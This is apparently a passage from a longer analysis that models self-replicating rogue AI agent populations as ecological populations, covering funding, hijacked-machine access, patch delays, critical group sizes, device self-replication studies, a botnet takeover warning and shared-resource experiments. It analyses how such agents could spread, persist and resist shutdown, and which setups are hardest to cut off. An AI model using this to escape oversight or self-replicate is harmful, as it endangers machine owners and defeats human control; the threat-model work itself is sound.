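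Suppose there are 1,000 host machines and each can run one agent. The population can't grow past 1,000 unless agents share machines, and then each would work more slowly. Because the agents have no stock from earlier years to live on, they can't grow to a number that the machines couldn't support later. If nothing else limited them, they would fill the machines and stay at that number, although a delayed response to crowding could still make their numbers swing, as the flies' did.

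The number of machines can still fall for other reasons, such as owners switching them off or a rental company closing an account. An agent has to stay on a machine to keep running, so the more important question is what lets it stay.

### Money can hide an overshoot

Agents have to earn back the money they spend on computing time. Their savings are therefore like a population's existing food supply, and their income is like the regrowth of that food.

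Suppose a population of AI agents starts with $100,000 and earns $1,000 a day in total, however many agents there are, because their market is no larger than that. Running an agent costs $10 a day, so the income can support 100 agents. The population starts with 10 agents and doubles every ten days.

| Day | Agents | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 20 | 40 | $116,000 |
| 33 | about 100 | $120,000 |
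| 50 | 320 | $105,000 |
| 60 | 640 | $69,000 |
| 65 | 910 | $36,000 |
| 69 | about 1,180 | 0 |

The agents have the most money on the day their number passes what their income can support. Nine days before the money runs out, they still have more than two-thirds of the original sum. When it is gone, their income pays for only 100 agents. The other 92% stop running as soon as the rental company cuts them off, whereas a starving reindeer can live for weeks on its fat.

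A bank balance is much easier to measure than a lichen mat, so agents that compared their spending with their income could see the problem weeks ahead. Checking only the balance would mislead them, because it rises for the first month.

The example also assumes that spending the savings doesn't reduce future income. That might not hold for fraud, since victims and banks could become more careful as losses mount. The agents would then be reducing both the stock and its regrowth.

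### Access lasts until someone notices

Agents that don't pay for machines need weak security or stolen passwords to use them. One agent can exploit a weakness without using it up, so it remains available to others until somebody discovers the intrusion and fixes the weakness. A single fix can cut agents off from many machines at once.

If 100,000 machines share a flaw and the manufacturer's patch reaches 90% of them, agents that rely on the flaw will lose about 90% of their machines, whether they were using 1,000 or 50,000. A severe winter can likewise kill the same share of a small herd as of a large one.

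But a larger population is more likely to prompt the repair. If each occupied machine has a one in 10,000 chance per day of leading someone to the flaw, 100 agents on 100 machines face a 1% daily risk of discovery. With 10,000 agents on as many machines, the risk is 63%. Discovery is therefore a delayed form of density dependence, because a repair takes time to prepare and install. If two weeks passed between discovery and repair, a population that doubled every four days would grow elevenfold in that time and then lose most of its machines. Of the three resources, access could produce the most sudden crash.

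The severity of the crash would depend on how many agents rely on the same weakness. Older worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, exploited particular known flaws, so repairing those flaws could stop them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a test program that uses an AI model to work out a different approach for each machine, and it spread on a network that included several kinds of computers and household devices. A population of agents that spread this way would lose only part of its access if one flaw were repaired.

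Access is also renewed as companies sell new insecure devices, programmers introduce new flaws, and thieves keep stealing passwords. If an owner restarts a machine and removes an agent without fixing the weakness, another agent can get in the same way. Many cheap devices never receive a fix, so they may remain available to agents for a long time, although they are poor places for an agent to work.

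### Anthropic's study of household devices

Zhou and Freeman, who work for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested whether agents could live on such devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on October 12, 2026, they conclude that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

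They first tested whether a small model could get an AI model working on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, succeeded on 8 of 9 types. Some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion.

They also ran a larger model, with 26 billion parameters, on 15 TV boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model, so each ran one piece of it. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes.

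Because each copy of the model needs 15 boxes, a million such boxes could run only about 67,000 copies. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online at once only 46% of the time, so the agents would need spare boxes or frequent replacements.

The third experiment tested copying. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices on a network closed off from the internet, and placed a self-copying program on one of them. Of the downloadable models they tested, only the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could direct the whole process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

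Small models also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If this happened outside the laboratory, a population could learn to use machines that its first members could not, which would increase its supply of usable machines as it spread.

Copying was much easier in the experiment than it would be in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the simulated devices required no login, and that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs and told them to spread. He is right that the test doesn't show whether agents would spread unprompted,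 but the study was about whether they could spread.

A more relevant limitation is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small to run it. The test population therefore depended on a computer that it had not acquired and could not have replaced.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double within days. They consider this slow for a worm, but they think the agents would be hard to eliminate because there is no central point to shut off. The experiment can't show how long the doubling would continue, because eight machines allow only three doublings from one. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making devices harder to enter and preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay."

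A cheap computer can run a small enough model on its own, but the model may not be very useful. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on the computer that controls the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, with a model a ninth the size of the one that succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types.

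### The dispute over a persistent botnet

A month before the device study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 12, 2026 essay that argued for slowing the development of AI. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) and hold it with a "persistent botnet," a network of hijacked computers under common control. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) explains that he had in mind a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

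A swarm of AI agents would need models and computing power to keep running, according to Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, an Axios article (Sabin, 2026), Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," since an ordinary botnet costs little to maintain once it has hijacked its devices. If the agents use a commercial model, the company that runs it can monitor them and cut them off. If they use a downloaded model, someone has to pay for the computing.

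Lee is right that the agents would depend on more than an ordinary botnet does, but they would not necessarily have to pay for it. The program that Guan and colleagues tested runs its AI model on the machines it takes over, so the owners of those machines pay. The number of accessible machines powerful enough to run a useful model would then limit the population.

Those machines are harder to find than TV boxes. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy needed at least one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, twenty times as much as a TV box has. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

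Agents can avoid moving so much data if they leave the model where it is. *personality self replicators* describes agents that are defined by a few text files and use a model running elsewhere. Copying the files is easy, but every copy still depends on an outside model. If many copies use the same company's model, that company can stop all of them at once.

| How the agents run | What they depend on | Who could stop them |
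|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | an account with the developer | the developer |
| Downloaded model on rented chips | money | the rental company |
| Downloaded model on hijacked data-center chips | access to valuable machines | the machines' owners |
| Small model on hijacked household devices | access to many weak machines | each owner separately |

The agents hardest to cut off would also have the slowest and least capable models. Amodei's scenario requires agents that are both highly capable and widespread, and no experiment has yet shown highly capable agents spreading widely across machines they obtained themselves. The device study adds some support for his warning, but it comes from his own company and concerns much weaker models than those he wrote about.

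Other specialists in Sabin's article disagree about how much of the internet a swarm would need to control. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because its networks and technologies differ so much. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software providers.

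AI agents could do serious damage without lasting as a population. If they spread for three weeks and then lost their access, they could still disrupt hospitals or banks in that time. The leash that Lee describes mainly affects whether the word "persistent" in Amodei's warning would apply.

### A base that keeps growing

Most of the islands in the earlier cases had a roughly fixed amount of land and food, but the world's supply of computing power is growing quickly. Suppose the world's AI chips could run 4.6 times as many agents each year as the year before.

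At that assumed rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months, far more slowly than a population that doubles every few days. The table shows how long one agent would take to multiply and fill all the available places, if there are 10 million places at the start and nothing slows the agents down before the places are full.

| Agents double every | If the number of places is fixed | If it grows 4.6 times a year |
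|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 93 days | 95 days |
| 30 days | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 90 days | 5.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 180 days | 11.5 years | never |

Even such rapid growth in chip capacity would postpone the limit by only about two days if agents doubled every four days. It could postpone the limit for years if agents multiplied only as fast as their money allowed, perhaps doubling every few months.

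The comparison overstates the fast-growing agents' prospects because the assumed growth is in AI chips, while Zhou and Freeman's doubling time applies to insecure household devices. Paying customers already use much of the new chip capacity, and its owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use. More chips would help rogue agents only if the agents could afford to use them or could break in unnoticed.

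Fast growth would also leave little time to react to a shortage. If the number of agents doubled every four days, they would go from filling 1% of the available places to filling all of them in about 27 days.

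## A growth model for AI agents, with scarcity and delay added

In the calculations so far, AI agents double at a steady rate from any starting number, but a small group might not be able to grow at all. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe a population of agents that gets better at breaking into computers as it gets larger. In their model, such a population grows only if it is larger than a critical size, and otherwise shrinks.

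In their equation, machines never run short, so it can't show whether the agents would exhaust the supply. Exploring that requires adding a limit on the number of machines and a delay in the defenders' response.

### What counts as one agent

Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, which they call units. A unit includes a model, tools, memory and a computing budget, and must be able to help add more units. Copied model weights don't count until a machine runs them as part of the group. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system. By this definition, the 15 TV boxes that jointly ran one model in Anthropic's experiment would be at most one unit.

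Besides making copies, the group could add units by stealing passwords to a commercial model, running a downloadable model on a hijacked machine, or recruiting an agent that is already running. It loses units when their budget runs out, their access ends or someone shuts them down.

### Additions against losses

Suppose first that every unit works alone. In each interval of length τ, it makes one attempt to add units, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of all units disappears in the same interval. This gives

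τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. With κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, each unit's attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because doubling the population doubles both additions and losses.

If the units cooperate, they make one joint attempt per interval, with a chance of success p(N) that depends on their number. Success lets each of them add κ units:

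τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

This would fit a group that finds one way into a network and uses it many times in parallel. The required chance of success is still μ/κ, but a group can now reach it by adding members, even if no member becomes more capable.

### Why success rises with group size

To get a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that each small increase in search depth solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth. But each extra level multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work rises exponentially too. Combining the two assumptions makes the chance of failure a power of the work done. If N units do N times the work of one, then

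p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the chance of success measured in a test with N_ref units. The exponent β is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time and β is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 lowers the failure rate only from 90% to 87.8%, but a population can double many times.

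### The critical population size

Growth starts where p(N) equals μ/κ. Writing p_crit for that ratio and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

With p_crit at 20%, the fraction is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives 463. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see the group shrink, although a group of 500 would be expected to grow.

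Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) gives other reasons why small populations of animals do badly, including difficulty finding mates, predators and inbreeding. With a strong Allee effect, extinction becomes a stable state, because a population slightly above zero falls back to zero.

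The critical size of 463 is very sensitive to the model's parameters. If defenders shut down units 50% faster, p_crit rises from 20% to 30% and the critical size rises to about 21,000. If only β changes, from 0.035 to 0.01, the critical size is about 2.1 million. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms of agents would bring dramatic gains in capability. If he is right, a low β is more realistic, and a threshold may exist only at sizes no group could reach.

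Luck also matters more than the equation suggests. A cooperating group makes one attempt at a time, so its successes and failures don't average out across members. With κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, a success enlarges the group by 40% and a failure shrinks it by 10%. At 463 units, the expected result of five attempts is one success and four failures, which would leave the group at 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or 92%, of its starting size. A typical group would need a success rate of about 24% to hold steady, which takes about 1,900 units. Between 463 and 1,900 units, most groups would shrink, but a few lucky ones would grow enough to raise the average.

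### Adding a limited number of machines

Crawley and Tanaka keep κ constant, so a successful group of a million adds as many units per member as a group of a thousand. They say that this ignores finite resources and that κ should vary with N if computing power or passwords become scarce. The extension below is an illustration and is not part of their paper.

Let H be the number of host machines, each able to run one unit. If units look for machines at random, a fraction N/H of those they find are already occupied, so additions fall by that fraction:

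τ dN/dt = N[κp(N)(1 − N/H) − μ]

The last two columns of the table show the chance of success multiplied by the share of machines still free. With the example's values, the population grows only where this product is above 20%.

| Units | Chance of success | With 100,000 machines | With 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| 1,100 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
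| 8,000 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 5.5% |
| 36,000 | 31.3% | 20.0% | – |
| 80,000 | 33.2% | 6.6% | – |

With 100,000 machines, a group grows only if it has between about 480 and 36,000 units. With 10,000 machines, no group grows, whatever its size. Small groups succeed too rarely, and by the time a group is large enough to succeed often, too many machines are occupied. Slightly more machines, about 10,300, would be enough for some groups to hold steady.

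| Host machines | Growth starts near | Growth stops near |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | never | – |
| 20,000 | 570 | 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 480 | 36,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | 462,000 |

As in the ordinary logistic equation, the upper number is a ceiling and the population does not crash, because growth depends only on the current number of units. At the ceiling, nearly two-thirds of the machines are free, because the agents lose machines as fast as they find new ones.

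Fisheries researchers use similar equations. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes one with a carrying capacity and a lower threshold, and reports evidence that ignoring the threshold when calculating safe catches has been a major cause of fishery collapses. A fish stock above the threshold can still be in danger, because a run of bad years can push it below.

The result for 10,000 machines depends on agents searching at random. Agents that cooperate well enough to break in together could probably also keep a list of occupied machines. They would then waste few attempts until nearly every machine was occupied, and a group of more than 463 agents could grow even with 10,000 machines.

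Scarcity also complicates the safety tests that Crawley and Tanaka recommend. They want laboratories to enlarge groups of agents step by step in controlled environments and estimate the critical size before deploying larger populations. But if the agents do search at random, a population of 1,000 would shrink in a test network of 10,000 machines and grow in a network of 100,000. To tell the two cases apart, a laboratory would have to measure the success rate, additions and losses separately, not just check whether the population grew.

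### Adding a late response

Agents encounter a shortage of unoccupied machines immediately, but defenders take time to detect and repair an intrusion. The delayed logistic equation used earlier for animal herds shows roughly what that delay could do. Here K is the number of agents at which the defenders' response would just cancel growth. K has to be well below the number of machines, or the agents would run out of machines before they could overshoot K by much.

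If we assume that the agents double every three days when nothing slows them, r is 0.231 per day. The earlier thresholds for r times the delay, 0.368 and 1.571, then correspond to delays of 1.6 and 6.8 days.

| Delay in the response | Behavior | Peak divided by trough | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.6 days | smooth approach to K | – | – |
| 1.6 to 6.8 days | overshoot, then shrinking swings | – | – |
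| 6.9 days | lasting cycles | 2.56 | 28 days |
| 9.1 days | lasting cycles | 42.3 | 41 days |
| 10.8 days | lasting cycles | 2,930 | 58 days |

Real delays are often longer than this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the intrusions the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, and that the median for espionage was 122 days. With a 14-day delay in the equation, a population that starts small would grow to more than nine times K, then fall to less than one ten-thousandth of K.

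But defenders would notice a large population sooner than a single intrusion. If the 14-day median reflects a constant daily chance of discovery, they would find the first of 1,000 independent intrusions after about half an hour on average. Discovery could take much longer on household devices, which hardly anyone monitors.

Repair is probably the slower step. IT Brew's *By the numbers* cites a Verizon report in which organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting. That is more than six times the delay at which lasting cycles begin.

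Slow patching doesn't necessarily produce a crash, though, because owners don't all patch on day 43. Suppose they start immediately and fix half of the remaining machines every 43 days, or about 1.6% a day. Agents that double every three days would easily outpace the patching, fill the available machines and then decline only as fast as those machines disappeared. The delayed logistic model produces a crash because the whole response arrives at once. A real response could also arrive all at once, through an automatic update or a rental company closing all the agents' accounts on the same day.

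The usual definition of a crash, a loss of 30% within a year, is too loose for agents that double every three days. A year is more than a third of the 2.6 years a reindeer herd takes to double. The same fraction of the agents' doubling time is just over a day, so the equivalent crash would be a 30% loss in that time.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling and Analysis of Bifurcation in a Delayed Worm Propagation Model*, found repeated outbreaks in a model of an ordinary computer worm. They simulated 500,000 computers, 50 of them infected at the start, with a detection system that waits before confirming an alarm, to avoid false alarms. With a wait of 5 seconds, the number of infected computers settled within four minutes. At 15 seconds it swung up and down before settling, and at 25 seconds the swings did not die out.

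The delay has this effect because it changes when vulnerable computers return to the network. It doesn't give the worm longer to spread, since computers awaiting quarantine in this model no longer infect others. Owners reinstall or replace infected computers, and 99% of the new ones arrive without the patch, while patched computers stay immune. The outbreaks depend on this continuing supply of unpatched computers, because the worm would eventually run out of computers to infect if every new one arrived patched.

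### Falling below the critical size

A deep fall is more dangerous for cooperating agents than for independent ones. Suppose a population peaks at 20,000 and the response comes 9.1 days late. With that delay, the peak is 42.3 times the trough, so the population falls to about 470. Independent agents that can grow at all could recover from 470, or even from one, but cooperating agents that need 480 to grow would die out. The comparison is rough because the delayed logistic has no critical size, but it shows how a late response could end a population that an immediate response would have held at a ceiling.

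*Multiple attractors and long transients in spatially structured populations* (2020) describes the same process in animals and calls it "essential extinction." If a population grows fast and then responds too strongly to crowding, it can fall straight from a high number to below its Allee threshold. Almost any starting size then leads to extinction. This happens in models with separate generations but not in the corresponding continuous models, where the population changes too smoothly to jump past its steady level.

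Losing machines is more dangerous to a cooperating population than losing members. If defenders shut down 90% of 36,000 agents but leave the 100,000 machines open, the remaining 3,600 are still far above the critical size and will regrow. Defenders would have to remove almost 99% of the original agents to end the population.

If a patch instead closes 90% of the machines, it also leaves 3,600 agents, but on only 10,000 machines. In the example, a group of any size fails to grow with so few machines, so the survivors dwindle, though very slowly once about 1,100 remain.

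For comparison, independent agents with the same κ and μ and a 30% success rate would add as many agents as they lose when a third of the machines are occupied, whether there are 100,000 machines or 10,000. The patch would cut their number from about 33,000 to 3,300, where it would hold steady.

Gradual patching would eventually have the same effect on the cooperating agents. If owners patched half of the remaining machines every 43 days, the number left would fall from 100,000 to 10,300 in about 141 days. After that, the group could no longer hold steady at any size.

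In *Multiple attractors and long transients*, movement between two populations can keep both alive even if each would die out alone. Two groups of agents on networks with different flaws could survive in a similar way if a patch hit one group while the other was large enough to send replacements.

### How far the comparison with grazing holds

Defenders differ from vegetation in ways that change the outcome. Companies can add monitoring after an attack and share what they learned, whereas lichen does not get harder to eat as reindeer graze it. A repaired flaw also normally stays repaired, while lichen grows back once the reindeer are gone. The lasting cycles in the delayed logistic depend on K staying the same after each collapse. For agents, this would happen only if new flaws and unprotected devices appeared fast enough to replace the ones defenders had fixed, or if defenders relaxed once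 attacks became rare.

The response can also get worse as the population grows. An outbreak large enough to disrupt companies' own systems could slow their repairs, and investigators can examine only a limited number of machines a day. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the fraction of units lost is the same at every population size, but they suggest letting it vary. The fraction could rise with population size if larger populations are easier to notice, or fall if they are harder to clean up.

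Another difference is that agents can stop without dying. A reindeer dies if it goes too long without food, but an agent consists of files and can resume where it stopped months later if those files survive and something restarts it. A paused agent does not count as a unit, so the active population could fall to zero and later return to thousands. If 2,000 paused agents restarted together, they would immediately exceed the critical size in the example. Falling below that size would be permanent only if the agents had lost their files, their machines or the means to restart together.

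Agents can also pass their knowledge on to later agents. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the chance of success depends only on the size of the group, so a group that has shrunk to 200 has the same chance as a new group of 200. But in Anthropic's device experiment, notes from earlier copies helped later ones succeed. If such notes raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90, though a patch could then make many of the notes useless.

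Nobody has measured the numbers needed to settle these questions. Crawley and Tanaka don't offer their figures as predictions, and they say the model can't show whether today's populations are near a threshold. The closest public data they found come from OpenAI, which tested 1, 4 and 16 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, where agents write working attacks on known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka's fits to these results give a β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the example's other values unchanged, the critical size would be anywhere from about 1,780 down to 88. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and writing an attack is only one step in setting up a new agent.

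The evidence on larger groups comes from other kinds of work. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, more than 600 times as many as in its published cybersecurity tests.

Cooperation may also stop helping before agents run short of machines. If all their results passed through one bottleneck, the useful work would level off, and below a certain β no group could grow. In another of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, coordination gets harder as the group expands, and growth is possible only between about 760 and 2,610 units, so the population has an upper limit even with unlimited machines. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how agents will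 interact at scale.

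## Experiments in which AI agents manage a limited resource

AI agents can read how much of a resource is left, calculate how fast it renews and agree to use less, whereas reindeer can't work out how long their lichen will last. In experiments since 2024, some groups of agents have done this. Many others drained a supply they could have sustained, especially when it could not meet everyone's needs.

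### GovSim's shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a resource. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

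Because the fish double, the agents can take half the stock each month without reducing it. When the lake is full, that is 10 tons each. Taking slightly more is enough to ruin the fishery. If each agent takes 11 tons a month, the next three months start with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and they empty the lake in the fourth month.

Piatti and colleagues counted a run as a success if the resource lasted twelve months. Besides the fishery, they used two scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Across all three, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of runs, and most models never did. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in all five of their runs. But GPT-4 Turbo failed in all five pasture runs, so its success depended on how the researchers described the problem.

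The agents struggled partly because they could not reliably calculate a sustainable catch. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable one no more than 30% of the time. Giving the agents one extra sentence, which stated the most each could catch without shrinking the resource, lengthened survival by an average of four months. With it, Claude 3 Haiku went from no successes in the fishery to five out of five. Discussion also helped. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22%.

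These models are now old, and GovSim's lake gives early warning of overfishing. A full lake holds only two months' worth of sustainable catches, so overfishing shows up in the next month's stock. A herd, by contrast, can overgraze lichen for years before the damage is noticeable. Agents that preserve GovSim's fish have shown that they can respond to a quick warning, which is easier than foreseeing a shortage decades ahead.

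### When the lake cannot feed everyone

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave the fishery two new features. The agents can starve, and in half of the main runs they can write their own laws. Five agents play for up to twelve rounds, and the stock follows

S(t+1) = min(C(t+1), 2 × max[0, S(t) − R(t)])

S is the stock, R is the agents' total catch, and C is the most fish the lake can hold. Each agent needs seven units a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings and starves if they run out. The laws are short computer programs that bind everyone once a majority votes for them. They can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member.

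Rehm ran eight models five times in each setting. A run counted as a success if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if a law had removed some members.

| Most fish the lake can hold | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
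| falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain from laws in the full-sized lake could be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.035 on its own, but 0.21 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. The models also differed greatly in their number of successes out of five in that lake.

| Model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
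| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without laws, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted fewer than three rounds on average. Groups of Mistral Large 3 never took more than the lake could replace, and the fish lasted all twelve rounds in every run. But the agents caught too little to live on, and on average fewer than two of the five survived to the end.

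In the smallest lake, five agents can run out of fish even if each takes only the seven units it needs per round. If the lake starts full, at 56 units, the second round starts with 42, three-quarters of a full lake. The third starts with 14, enough for two agents, and then the fish are gone. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups lasted exactly seven rounds in all ten of their runs in this lake, with and without laws. That is about how long the fish would last if the agents kept taking what they needed.

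The sustainable catch of 28 units is exactly enough for four agents, so removing one member in time would have saved the rest. The agents proposed many laws to remove members but rarely passed them. In this setting, they made 118 proposals to remove specific members, 91 of which covered at least two members at once. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four agents, including the one that proposed it, and that run was the only one of 40 to succeed.

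The form of the proposal affected the vote far more than its content did. Rehm took one removal law from a run and asked the models to vote on different versions of it. They approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the same removal would happen in a later round. Two-thirds of their written reasons mentioned the removal, so in most cases they had understood the delayed version.

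Rehm also tested two ways to help the groups in the smallest lake succeed. Letting the agents reason at length before they proposed laws and made decisions raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successes came from shrinking the group. Giving the group 100 units of shared savings at the start also raised the rate to 27.5%, but ten of those eleven successful groups kept all five members.

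Five agents fall seven units short each round, so 100 units of savings cover the gap for about 14 rounds, long enough to finish the twelve-round game. In a longer game, the groups that relied on savings would have run out, much as a herd does when it has eaten its accumulated food. A group of four could have continued indefinitely.

### One agent's foresight and a group's

An agent that understands exactly how a resource renews may still have little reason to conserve it. In GovSim's lake, a ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons the next month, as long as the lake is below its limit. An agent with the lake to itself would get both tons. If five agents share the catch equally, the agent that left the ton gets back only 0.4 tons.

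More generally, if a resource multiplies by g each round and n agents share it equally, an agent that spares one unit gets back g/n units in the next round, so it gains by then only if g is greater than n. If lichen grows by 4% a year, an animal that shares its range with just one other would get back only 0.52 units for each unit it spares. So separate agents with better foresight can still deplete the resource, but more deliberately. Restraint becomes worthwhile if each agent's restraint affects what the others do, for example if they have agreed on a limit and will respond when someone breaks it.

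In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could not make such agreements. For 24 rounds, four copies of a model each ran a household that drew electricity from a shared reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

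The reserve renewed itself logistically, fastest when it was half full. The households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round, and the researchers changed only the speed of renewal. All three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, preserved the reserve when its maximum renewal rate at least matched the households' needs. When needs exceeded that rate by 10%, every model let the reserve sink below half of its capacity. When they exceeded it by 20%, the models practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs.

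A small cut in use would have prevented this. In the scarcest setting, the half-full reserve renewed by about 9.2 kilowatt-hours a round. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the households could have kept it at that level if each had used about half a kilowatt-hour less per night, out of a nightly demand of ten. If they had drawn the full 11 kilowatt-hours each round, the reserve would have emptied in the tenth round. It actually took between 14 and 20 rounds on average, depending on the model, so the agents slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Over 90% of the resulting shortfall in supply came in the second half of the run, and it fell on the same agents that had drained the reserve.

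Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal planners would have done. A single planner acting for the whole group would have preserved the reserve. Four self-interested planners would have preserved it too, provided they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they drained it under scarcity. Patient agents can therefore preserve a shared resource even if each cares only about itself, which is an important qualification to the arithmetic above. The real agents' results resembled those of planners who used 90 to 92%. This doesn't measure how patient the models are, since planning poorly or misunderstanding how the resource renews would produce the same results.

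With greater reasoning effort, Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full mark fell from 46% to 10%, but the results for GPT and Grok did not clearly change. Rehm's agents benefited more from reasoning, perhaps because an agent could turn its conclusion into a law that bound the others. None of the models in these two studies was among the strongest available by late 2026, so stronger models might do better, at least where they can make binding agreements.

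How much restraint agents show also depends on the researchers' instructions. In another of Rehm's tests, models in the scarcest setting voted on a law that would remove them from the group. They approved it 34% of the time with no added instruction, 91% after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. An experiment with cooperative instructions is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave if their operators told them to keep themselves running no matter what.

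### Agents competing for a fixed number of places

Agents can't deplete computing time as they can a fish stock, but too many can still try to use it at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied such overload with seven very small language models, each with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In every round, each agent either tried to use a resource or held back. The resource had room for one to six agents. The agents could see how many had tried in recent rounds, but not the limit.

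The simplest agents flipped a weighted coin to decide whether to try to use the resource. If it had room for two of seven agents, each tried two-sevenths of the time. Johnson then added a mix of different models, the ability to learn from past results, and a tendency to form groups. The coin-flippers overloaded the resource least often when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, but when it had room for more, a mixture of models that learned did better and almost never overloaded it.

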